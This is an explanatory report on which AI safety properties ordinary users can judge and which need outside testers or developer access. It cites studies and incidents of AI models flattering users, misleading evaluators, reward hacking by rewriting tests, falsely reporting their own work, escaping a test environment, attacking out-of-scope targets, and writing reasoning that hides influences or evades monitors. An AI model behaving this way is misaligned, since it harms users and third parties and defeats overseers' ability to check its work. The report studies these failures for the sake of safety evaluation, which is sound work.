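# Which AI safety properties users can judge in use and which need outside access

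## What users, outside testers and developers can each see

A safety property is a feature of how an AI system behaves or was made that affects whether it causes harm or acts against the intentions of its users or developers. Examples include accuracy on medical questions, even-handed treatment of different groups of people, and the absence of tendencies that the model does not disclose when asked. Anyone who uses a chatbot can see some of these properties, but others show only in the model's internal numbers, in the company's records, or when somebody compares many people's conversations. Users complain about the failures they notice, but somebody else has to look for the rest.

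A medical case report, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt and decided to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he spent three months replacing sodium chloride with sodium bromide he had bought online. Bromide is toxic in large amounts, and his blood contained 1,700 milligrams per litre, when the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. He hallucinated and tried to escape from the hospital, where he spent three weeks before recovering.

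The man knew his question and the reply, and he could judge whether the reply was clear, friendly and to the point. He could not tell from it whether someone else asking the same question would get the same reply, which training material the idea of replacing chloride with bromide came from, what instructions the company had placed before his question, or whether anyone had tested the model on questions about diet.

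His doctors knew even less about the conversation. They never saw the log, and inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, both long since superseded. They then asked version 3.5 what can replace chloride. The reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The test showed that the model could produce such an answer, but not what the man had read, since replies vary and depend on what came earlier in the conversation. A developer with the log could have read the whole exchange without learning what the man put on his food.

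### How a chatbot is built and served

Developers begin with training data, a very large collection of text, images or sound, much of it from the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they feed billions or trillions of examples to a network of connected processing units, and the training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the model makes mistakes. These strengths, called weights, are numbers set by training rather than by hand, and they determine how the model turns input into output. A second stage, post-training, refines the model, often by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they do not. Developers usually alternate between post-training and internal tests until they are satisfied with the results.

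The model is only one part of the system a person uses. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. A system may also include filters that block harmful text. A system with software that lets the model plan and act on a computer is an agent. A user who gets a refusal cannot easily tell whether the model or a filter produced it.

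Providers also put their own instructions, the system prompt, before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* page publishes one version for each current Claude model, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that Anthropic does not publish. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) asked the newest Claude model about a tool for ending abusive conversations. Its answer included detailed rules that are not in the published text and attributed them to extra blocks added when certain features are switched on. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence on its own, but this one agrees with Anthropic's statement that unpublished versions exist. Hidden prompts can also affect developers who pay for direct access to a model. Willison (2025) described one in GPT-5 and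 asked OpenAI to document it.

A provider that runs a model on its own computers can keep logs of conversations, study them and update the system. When a developer releases the weights for anyone to download, outsiders can inspect the model as closely as they like, but the developer cannot see what people do with the copies.

### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts ways of examining an AI system by what the examiner can access. The table lists the three kinds of access that matter most here, with examples of the checks each permits.

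| Kind of access | What the holder can do | Checks it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs to a model and read its outputs, and nothing more | Running a fixed set of test questions; trying by hand to provoke a harmful answer |
| White-box | Inspect or alter the weights and the internal activity they produce | Studying the mechanism behind an answer; retraining the model slightly to see whether dormant abilities surface |
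| Outside-the-box | Examine training data, code, internal test results and deployment records, and question staff | Tracing a fault to a dataset; assessing the developer's precautions |

Many kinds of access fall between black-box and white-box, and Casper and colleagues call these grey-box. An examiner might see, for instance, the probability that the model gave to each possible next word. Someone can have white-box access without outside-the-box access, or the reverse. For example, a person who has downloaded a model's weights may know nothing about its training data and have no access to the company's files.

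An ordinary user already has black-box access: they can submit a query and receive a response without knowing how the system produced it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives ChatGPT and Google Search as examples. An outside tester therefore differs from a user in method. The tester can ask the same question five hundred times, change one word and ask again, or try situations that have not yet arisen, while a user has their own purpose and usually asks once.

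Users and outside testers may be examining different products. Anthropic notes that updates to the system prompts in its apps do not apply to its programming interface (API), which other software uses to send requests to the model. A tester who uses the API, which is convenient for running many queries, may miss behaviour that the app's instructions cause or find behaviour that they suppress.

Cross-user aggregation means pooling or comparing many people's conversations or reports to find patterns that no single one shows. It doesn't require access to the model's weights. Providers are well placed to do it because they hold the logs, but users who compare notes, journalists who collect complaints and researchers who collect donated chats can do it on a smaller scale. Even one customer's pooled history can be informative. The AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property* observes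 that misuse is easier to catch afterwards than to prevent reply by reply, partly because an analyst can look at hundreds of an account's queries together.

### Goods that the buyer cannot judge

Economists have studied a similar problem in how buyers judge goods. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated qualities that buyers can judge before paying from qualities that show only in use. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, gives clothes as an example of the first kind and wine as an example of the second. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, by Darby and Karni (1973), added qualities that are expensive to judge even after purchase. Goods with these qualities are called credence goods because buyers have to take them on trust.

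Car repair is the standard example of a credence problem. A motorist whose car runs again knows that the fault has gone, but not whether a cheaper repair would have worked as well or whether the mechanic fitted the part on the bill. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways this can go wrong: the expert does too little, does too much, or charges for work that was never done. The buyer's exposure depends on what they know. The review cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. A customer who can make the diagnosis unaided may have no credence problem.

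An AI system has all these kinds of qualities. A subscriber can compare prices beforehand, and a programmer finds out on first use whether generated code runs. The bill for an API can be purely a credence quality. Providers commonly charge by the token, a short chunk of text, and *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) points out that the same word can be split into different numbers of tokens. A model might generate "Damascus" as two tokens and the provider might report four, but the customer sees the same eight letters either way. The paper shows that such overcharging is possible and that customers could not detect it, but does not allege that any provider does it.

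Experiments suggest that people are poor at deciding when to rely on an AI system, even when they can see its quality after use. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built an artificial market in which participants worked through three tasks of ten rounds each and could hand any decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. With no information about quality, participants used the systems too little when few were poor and too much when many were, and they learned only slightly from round to round. Showing them each system's accuracy, but not how well it would generalise, improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. With full information, participants avoided the poor systems but handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right nine times in ten. A person with a legal or medical question often has a harder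 task than these participants, since they may never find out how good the answer was.

In a credence market, where buyers can't judge quality even after the purchase, the traditional remedies are to let the buyer verify the work or to make the seller liable for it. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports experiments in which AI agents played both expert and customer in such a market. The expert agents always cheated unless their designers had explicitly given them a concern for others, and in one-off transactions only liability made the market work.

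The main limit of the comparison with the mechanic is that an AI developer, like its users, often doesn't know about a problem. Credence theory is about a seller who knows the right repair and may exploit the customer's ignorance. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside the case closest to AI, in which experts differ in their ability to diagnose. Very probably nobody at OpenAI knew that a man was reading about bromide. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI concedes that training can inadvertently teach conduct inconsistent with that document, and that real use contains edge cases "that only show up at scale". Forcing developers to disclose what they know will therefore not be enough, because someone must first find the problems.

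Credence theory also assumes that the buyer bears the loss. When a fraudster uses a chatbot to write a persuasive email, however, the fraudster gets what they wanted and the harm falls on whoever opens it. The theory treats the buyer's judgement as fixed, but a chatbot can talk with the buyer for hours, which may change how the buyer judges.

### Five questions to ask of any safety property

A single system such as ChatGPT has safety properties of every sort, so the question of whether users can judge its safety as a whole has no useful answer. It is more useful to ask the following about each property.

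1. Does the property show in the user's own conversation? OpenAI promises never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to compromise objectivity intentionally. It also makes commitments about its intention to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue. The company itself describes such commitments as going "beyond directly measurable model behavior". A fair and useful reply is what a user would see if OpenAI kept its word, and also what the user would see most of the time if it did not. Cen and Alur reach the same limit from the tester's side: queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions.

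2. Does it occur often enough to be met? *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025, looking among other things for exchanges with severe potential to distort a user's grasp of reality. At the rate it found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 of them daily. That is roughly one in 1,300. If such exchanges were spread evenly, a person who had three conversations a day would wait over a year for one. They are not spread evenly: software development, about 40% of use, carried minimal risk, so many regular users would never meet a case and could honestly report that nothing was wrong.

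3. Has the user a standard to check it against? The man who ate bromide had the text in front of him and had studied nutrition at college, and he still did not recognise the danger. Poison-control specialists and a blood test supplied the standard in the end. More access to the model would not have helped him; a pharmacist would.

4. Can it be judged without seeing other people's conversations? New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, and Cen and Alur use that law as their case study. The auditor has to compare outcomes across groups. A rejected applicant sees one rejection, which looks the same whether the tool is fair or not. Rarity has nothing to do with it here, since a biased tool may apply its bias to every application it scores.

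5. Does it leave the user's judgement intact? Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You’re Not Crazy*, report on a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who became delusional in the setting of chatbot use. They caution that it remains unclear how far such cases are new illness and how far they are existing illness made worse. On either reading, a favourable rating from a user in that state would be poor evidence about the replies, and the same doubt applies in milder form to anyone whom a chatbot has flattered or persuaded.

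## Judging answers and actions in ordinary use

Users judge an AI system best when they already have what they need to recognise a failure. Someone who asked for a reply in French, under 200 words and without bullet points can see at once whether they got it. They can also tell when the tone is wrong for a letter of condolence, or when the last paragraph of a reply contradicts the first. A tax accountant will spot a wrong tax threshold that most people would copy onto the form.

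Users can recognise needless refusals nearly as easily. A nurse who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous can tell that a refusal is needless because she knows why she is asking, which is information the chatbot lacks. But a person who wants to poison a relative will also call the refusal needless, so complaints are better evidence of how often refusals annoy people than of how often the model was wrong to refuse.

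Users can see some of an agent's failures outside the conversation. A deleted file is missing the next time somebody looks for it, and an unwanted purchase appears on the card statement. In *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, the project Reward Hacking in the Wild published 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, taken from people's public posts. The reports are unverified, and a language model sorted them into overlapping categories. About 43% describe an agent doing more than the user wanted, 17% a destructive action, 1.2% tampering with tests, and 0.4% hidden backdoors (secret ways into a system). People can only report what they notice, so the last two figures are poor evidence of how often agents tamper with tests or add backdoors.

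### How people notice flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It is harder to recognise than a broken instruction because the reply is pleasant and may even be right. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied how people spot it. They searched the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT for 73 terms, such as "flattery", "compliments" and "sycophantic", and kept material from the second half of 2025. That gave them 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments by 54,014 users. They found four ways of detecting it:

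- **Stock phrases of praise.** Users came to recognise openings such as "Beautiful" or "Perfect", and closing offers of more help.
- **The user's own knowledge.** One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup proposed business ideas they knew to be weak, and it endorsed every one.
- **Comparison with other sources.** People put the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, looked things up in books or on Google, or compared releases of ChatGPT. Some said that rival chatbots criticised work that ChatGPT had praised.
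- **Inconsistent answers.** Users saw the model reverse its position when they pushed back or worded the question differently. One complained that it always told them they were correct, which they knew they were not.

Stock compliments are the easiest sign to spot but the least informative, since a reply can endorse a terrible plan without them. Users can run a real test by proposing a deliberately bad idea, but only where they can already tell good ideas from bad. Consulting a second chatbot requires no expertise, though it may make the same mistake as the first. Asking the same question with the opposite slant takes a minute, and if the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, though the user still has to find out which.

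The study cannot show what share of users notice flattery, because its search terms selected people who were already discussing it or something close to it. People who were flattered into a bad decision without realising it would not have posted about it. The study also cannot show that the complaints were right, because the researchers had only the posts, not the full conversations. Noshin and colleagues add that Reddit's users are younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than the public, and that the methods people used on ChatGPT may not work on other models. Experiments that expose people to flattering and plain replies can include those who don't notice flattery.

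### Wrong answers that look right

An experimenter who knows which answers contain factual errors can count how many of them people accept as correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported an influential early test. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the kind of post-training that rewards outputs people prefer. Usually, developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the main model to score well with it. The study compared two small models before and after RLHF. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, or ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run the program on their own tests.

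The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators accepted many more of their wrong outputs. The share of wrong outputs accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. It rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for questions about passages with one reward model, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The trained models invented quotations and statistics that evaluators found convincing. Their arguments also became more consistent; before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which exposed the error. The faulty programs became harder to read, and some passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote.

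Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that bugs had made the training unrealistic. The software cut the passages so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the right answer, and the reward model never saw the passage. A model in that position can only learn to sound right. They reran one of the three set-ups with the full passages and a newer model, and training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

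The 2024 experiment is therefore weak evidence about what ordinary training does to models. It is better evidence about how well people judge a model's code, because evaluators accepted nearly half of the trained model's faulty programs even though they knew Python, could run the code and earned more for correct verdicts. This result doesn't depend on how the model came to write those programs.

Newer experiments avoid the dispute about training because they take answers from existing models. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most of them could follow the problems but not solve them. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct verdict. People who saw only the answer were right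 53.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A written argument for the answer raised accuracy to 58.3%, mostly because people became more willing to accept any answer. They accepted 75% of the right answers, up from 61%, but the paper's figures imply that they also accepted about 58% of the wrong ones, up from 53%. Readers who saw arguments both for and against did slightly better, at 60.4%, and accepted about 47% of the wrong answers. Each group had only 25 people, so the smaller differences could be chance. A current chatbot will be wrong much less than half the time on most questions, so users who trust it will more often be right, but its errors are no easier to find.

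Length also matters, though the evidence is thin. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people, mostly professionals, to judge GPT-5's answers to fifteen reasoning questions. They planted errors in seven answers by changing the conclusion but not the reasoning above it. By their estimates, people caught 25% of the errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. Seven wrong answers across three lengths are too few to separate the effect of length from the difficulty of particular questions, and even the "long" answers were at most 150 words. Many people missed the errors even though the conclusion no longer followed from the reasoning, which a careful reader could see without outside knowledge.

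Users seem to notice inconsistency more readily than error. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which people responded more to whether a model's answers were consistent than to whether they were correct. This fits the Reddit users who caught ChatGPT reversing itself. Checking for consistency comes most naturally to people, but it will not catch a model that is wrong in the same way every time.

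Material from outside the model seems to help users judge its answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers using the full source document, a tool that found relevant passages in it, or a model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. With the passages, they worked faster than with the full document, at about the same quality. The explanations also saved time, but participants relied on them too much and made more mistakes, and long answers seemed to make this worse. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) likewise concludes that a model's justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones only when people also have suitable external information.

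### One coding task

Code should be easier to judge than medical advice, because anyone can run it. Suppose the owner of a bicycle-hire shop, who cannot program, asks an agent to rebuild the booking page so customers can log in and see their bookings. The site already has automated tests, short programs that check whether the code gives the right results.

If the new code breaks something the tests cover, such as the weekend price, whoever runs the tests sees a failure message. Running them takes a minute and requires only knowing the command, so the owner can do it. The owner has to run the tests personally or set up a service that runs them, because an agent can report passes for tests that failed or never ran.

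The agent might also rewrite the test to expect the wrong price, and the owner would then see the same passes that honest work would produce. A programmer can catch this in a few minutes by looking through the list of changed files, although some changes to tests are legitimate and somebody has to decide which. If the agent instead writes code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected results, the test files don't change, and the programmer has to read the new code or try inputs the agent has not seen.

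Researchers call both tricks reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes agents doing this, sometimes after being told not to. The terms of the job also affect whether agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. When several agents share a job, catching one cheat may not stop others from cheating. In another of Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had already rejected.

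The owner could pay a second model to review the work, which would probably cost much less than a programmer. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared this with two other checks on programming problems that were easy to cheat on. The model reviewer was highly effective in clear cases, and extra tests hidden from the agent added little. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspection and model reviewers can both be unreliable. Efroni instead plants known opportunities to cheat in the task, so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This works for a benchmark, but a shop owner's website has no such planted opportunities.

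A security hole is harder to catch. Suppose each booking has a number in its web address, and the code checks that the visitor has logged in but not that the booking is theirs. A customer who changes 1041 to 1042 in the address sees a stranger's name and phone number. Every test passes because each one has a customer open their own booking, and the owner who tries the page sees nothing wrong. Anyone who thinks of changing the number can try it in five minutes. A security specialist would think of it, but the owner would have to pay for hours of work to look for this and similar holes, and a clean review would not prove that there were none.

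The last fault appears only when two people book the last bicycle in the same fraction of a second, and the site confirms both. Neither customer can detect it from home, because each receives a normal confirmation. If this happens once in 10,000 bookings and the shop takes 30 a day, the owner would wait about eleven months on average to see it. Someone testing with ordinary bookings would need about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of hitting the fault. An engineer who suspects it can send two requests at once and may expose it in an afternoon.

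### The agent's account of its own work

The shop owner will probably read only the agent's summary, not the code. That summary may condense hours of work and thousands of lines of records into a paragraph. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined how often such accounts mislead, using 8,600 real coding sessions from a public collection called SWE-chat and from the researchers' own work. A language model compared what each agent had told the user with the session's record, and a second model argued against every finding marked severe. The agent severely oversold its work in 1.8% of the public sessions, and in 1.9% it seriously weakened some form of monitoring or review without permission.

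In one session, an agent was supposed to interview the user about how a product should behave, but its tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each one, saved them as the user's decisions and presented a summary. The user caught it because they knew that nobody had asked them anything. In a milder case, an agent listed a menu link under "Verified working" although it could not log in to the page containing the link, and the user could check the link by looking at the screen. A false statement that all the tests passed is harder to catch, because the only evidence against it may be that a command is missing from a long record.

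Asking the agent whether it cheated is a weak check. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit to cheating when asked. Some agents also take steps to avoid detection. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the evaluation organisation METR lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and used some form of deception. METR looks for such cases, so the proportion is not an estimate of how agents usually behave.

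### How much cheating varies between models

The shop owner's risk depends heavily on which model they choose. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. An agent cheats if, for example, it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The figures for Claude and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report on the results, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

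| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Customers can't reliably judge how often a model cheats by who developed it, since the rates for Google's three models range from 8% to 63%. They wouldn't learn it quickly from experience either. Suppose a customer has a programmer check ten finished tasks thoroughly enough to catch all cheating, and the models cheat at the rates in the table. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the programmer would almost certainly find some. The chance of finding none is 43% with Gemini 4 Neon and 92% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Ten tasks without cheating would therefore be weak evidence of which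 of those two models the customer had, even though Neon cheats ten times as often as Astra.

Gray Swan can measure the difference because it runs the same scenarios many times on every model. Its percentages may differ from the rates in ordinary work, where an agent may have more or fewer opportunities to cheat. The company keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how realistic the items are. The ranking is probably more useful to a customer than the exact percentages.

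### When somebody else bears the harm

Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting what it had done. The person who set the task would have got the space they asked for and had no reason to complain. The other team would have found its file missing, with no conversation to read and perhaps no idea that an agent was involved.

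This has also happened outside a simulation. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face had no part in the test. The bicycle shop's customers are in a similar position on a smaller scale. A customer whose phone number leaks through the booking page never saw the owner's request or the agent's summary, and may learn of the leak only when a stranger calls.

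## What a model's explanations and displayed reasoning reveal

The owner of the bicycle shop could ask the agent why it changed a test, or read the reasoning that some products display while a model works. A language model writes both kinds of text one token at a time, like all its other text, and neither is a recording of the process that produced the result.

### Where the text comes from

When a model explains an earlier answer, it writes a new reply that fits the conversation so far, including that answer. The explanation may draw on the same internal activity that led to the answer, but it doesn't have to. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can fail to describe accurately how they do calculations. Even a correct statement a model makes about itself may not come from self-examination. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based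 language model" may only be repeating a phrase it learned in training.

Displayed reasoning comes before the answer. Developers train reasoning models to write a chain of thought, working notes in which the model tries approaches and checks intermediate results. These notes become part of the model's input, so unlike a later explanation, they can change the answer. But training mainly rewards good answers, so the notes only have to be useful, and a model can do a lot without them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an AISI test in which models solved maths problems with no written reasoning. AISI put Astra's time horizon, a measure of how long such problems would take a person, at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk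 and still answered correctly.

### What users get to see

Most users of the leading products never see the model's full reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for programmers, explains that the API never returns Claude's raw reasoning. It returns either a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newest models, an empty field. Customers pay for the full reasoning either way. If a programmer asks some of these models to set out their internal reasoning in the reply, the request may be refused.

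The essay *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* reported in 2025 that OpenAI displayed only a summary of its models' reasoning, and that no tool existed for checking such summaries against the full text. It praised Anthropic for showing everything, which Anthropic no longer does. Google also withdrew the raw reasoning of its Gemini models, and VentureBeat quoted a developer who could no longer "accurately diagnose any issues" without it. Asking a model for its reasoning doesn't always work. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), GPT-5 declined 99 of 100 requests to share its reasoning, though it still gave the answer. No other model tested did this.

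People who run a model with downloadable weights can read all of its reasoning. Much of the detailed evidence on whether reasoning can be trusted therefore comes from models that most people don't use.

### Slipping a hint into the question

Researchers call displayed reasoning faithful if it accurately mentions the things that influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a version of the same experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. It works in four steps:

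1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. One hint says that a Stanford professor favours it, another that the model itself chose it in an earlier conversation, and another that it comes from a stolen answer key.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

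Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. When models had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

The models Young tested did better, with an overall acknowledgment rate of 69.7% and a range from 39.7% to 89.9%. They acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79% of cases, the professor in 54% and their own supposed earlier answer in 36%. A reader would therefore be more likely to learn of an obvious breach of the rules than of ordinary deference, even though users are more likely to prompt deference.

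These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Chen and colleagues measured 39%. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the gap. A second way of scoring Young's data raised the overall figure to 82.6%. The length of the reasoning is also not a reliable sign of whether it is faithful. Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer, but Young found no consistent relationship across models.

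Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words that referred to the hint. Some results are below.

| Model | Reasoning mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Average of all 12 | 87.5% | 28.6% |

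Young takes the gap as a sign that models suppress what they recognise in their reasoning. A more ordinary explanation for some of it is that the prompt asked for one of four answers and didn't ask what had influenced the choice. Either way, someone who saw only GPT-OSS-120B's answers would never have learned of a hint that its reasoning mentioned nine times in ten.

A hint experiment can only test faithfulness when a model follows the hint, which Young's models did in 20% to 45% of runs on average. It also relies on artificial prompts. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on naturally worded questions too. Models had systematic biases that did not appear in their reasoning, and they sometimes took plainly illogical shortcuts. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not reliably so.

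### Why developers read it anyway

Reasoning that leaves out an influence can still expose a great deal of misconduct. In one of AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope. The actions alone would have shown the attack, but the reasoning also showed that the model had considered the limits of its task before crossing them. Sometimes Astra asked for permission, received only an automated message, and went ahead. In some of those cases its reasoning had identified the message as automated, which makes an innocent misunderstanding much less likely.

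OpenAI's tests support the same conclusion. OpenAI gives a second model, the monitor, different parts of the record and asks it what the first model did. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such monitoring as an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy, and the company now applies it to all of Astra's work with tools. Anthropic likewise reports that the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 is "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior".

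Displayed reasoning may be becoming less informative, however. In March 2026 OpenAI described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". By September, it reported that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor. The reasoning was shorter, often left out evidence a monitor needed, and was sometimes empty. Astra could also evade some monitors when instructed to. In a test using health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave an "independent-looking rationale". Yet Astra's final answers mentioned that opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. This made the influence easier for users to notice in Astra's answers than in Sol's, but harder for a monitor that read only the reasoning.

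That month, Anthropic found something similar in its newest model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the best the company has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Training itself can also make displayed reasoning less reliable. If developers reward reasoning for how it looks, a model may learn to write acceptable-looking reasoning while behaving as before. OpenAI accidentally trained some models this way and later checked for harm. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside review by Redwood Research, estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused.

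### Asking a model about itself

Some self-reports are accurate. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reviews experiments in which a model trained to follow an unstated rule could sometimes state the rule afterwards. Further training improved this ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour, which suggests that the first model had information about itself that was not in the records.

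Other researchers alter a model's internal activity without changing the text it receives, then ask the model about that activity, so an accurate report can't come from rereading the conversation. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found a causal link between the altered state and the report. Lindsey also obtained accurate reports, but not consistently.

Questions about everyday conduct give much worse results. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models said they would do in a described situation with what they did. The correlation was +0.04, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models almost always denied sycophancy and understated harmful behaviour in general. Asking which of two situations would more often lead to the behaviour raised the correlation to +0.22. Asking how AI assistants in general would behave gave a correlation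 of +0.16 and removed most of the understatement. So the models' correct answers probably reflected common knowledge about chatbots, which another chatbot could have supplied.

Self-reports have failed in narrower tests too. *Agentic Large Language Models* also describes work by Song and colleagues, who asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that when models rate their internal states with a number, the rating does draw on those states, but asking the question disturbs those states.

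Most of the accurate reports come from experiments in which researchers had trained the model to report on itself or had given it a known rule or state, so they could check the report. A user who asks "Are you flattering me?" has neither advantage. Some models have also denied having behaviours that researchers had implanted in them.

### Training models to admit misconduct

Developers can reward a model for reporting its own failures. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. After the model finishes a task, the system asks it for a confession, a second output that lists what a good answer should have done and whether the model's answer did it. Another model judges the confession only for honesty. A model that cheated keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and can earn more by reporting it. According to ML Safety Newsletter's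 *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI applied this method to GPT-5 in 25% of its training runs on tasks.

The method relies on honesty being easier than a convincing lie. If a false confession would fool the judge half the time, a true one earns more on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. This should often hold, since pointing to a rigged test is easier than solving the original problem.

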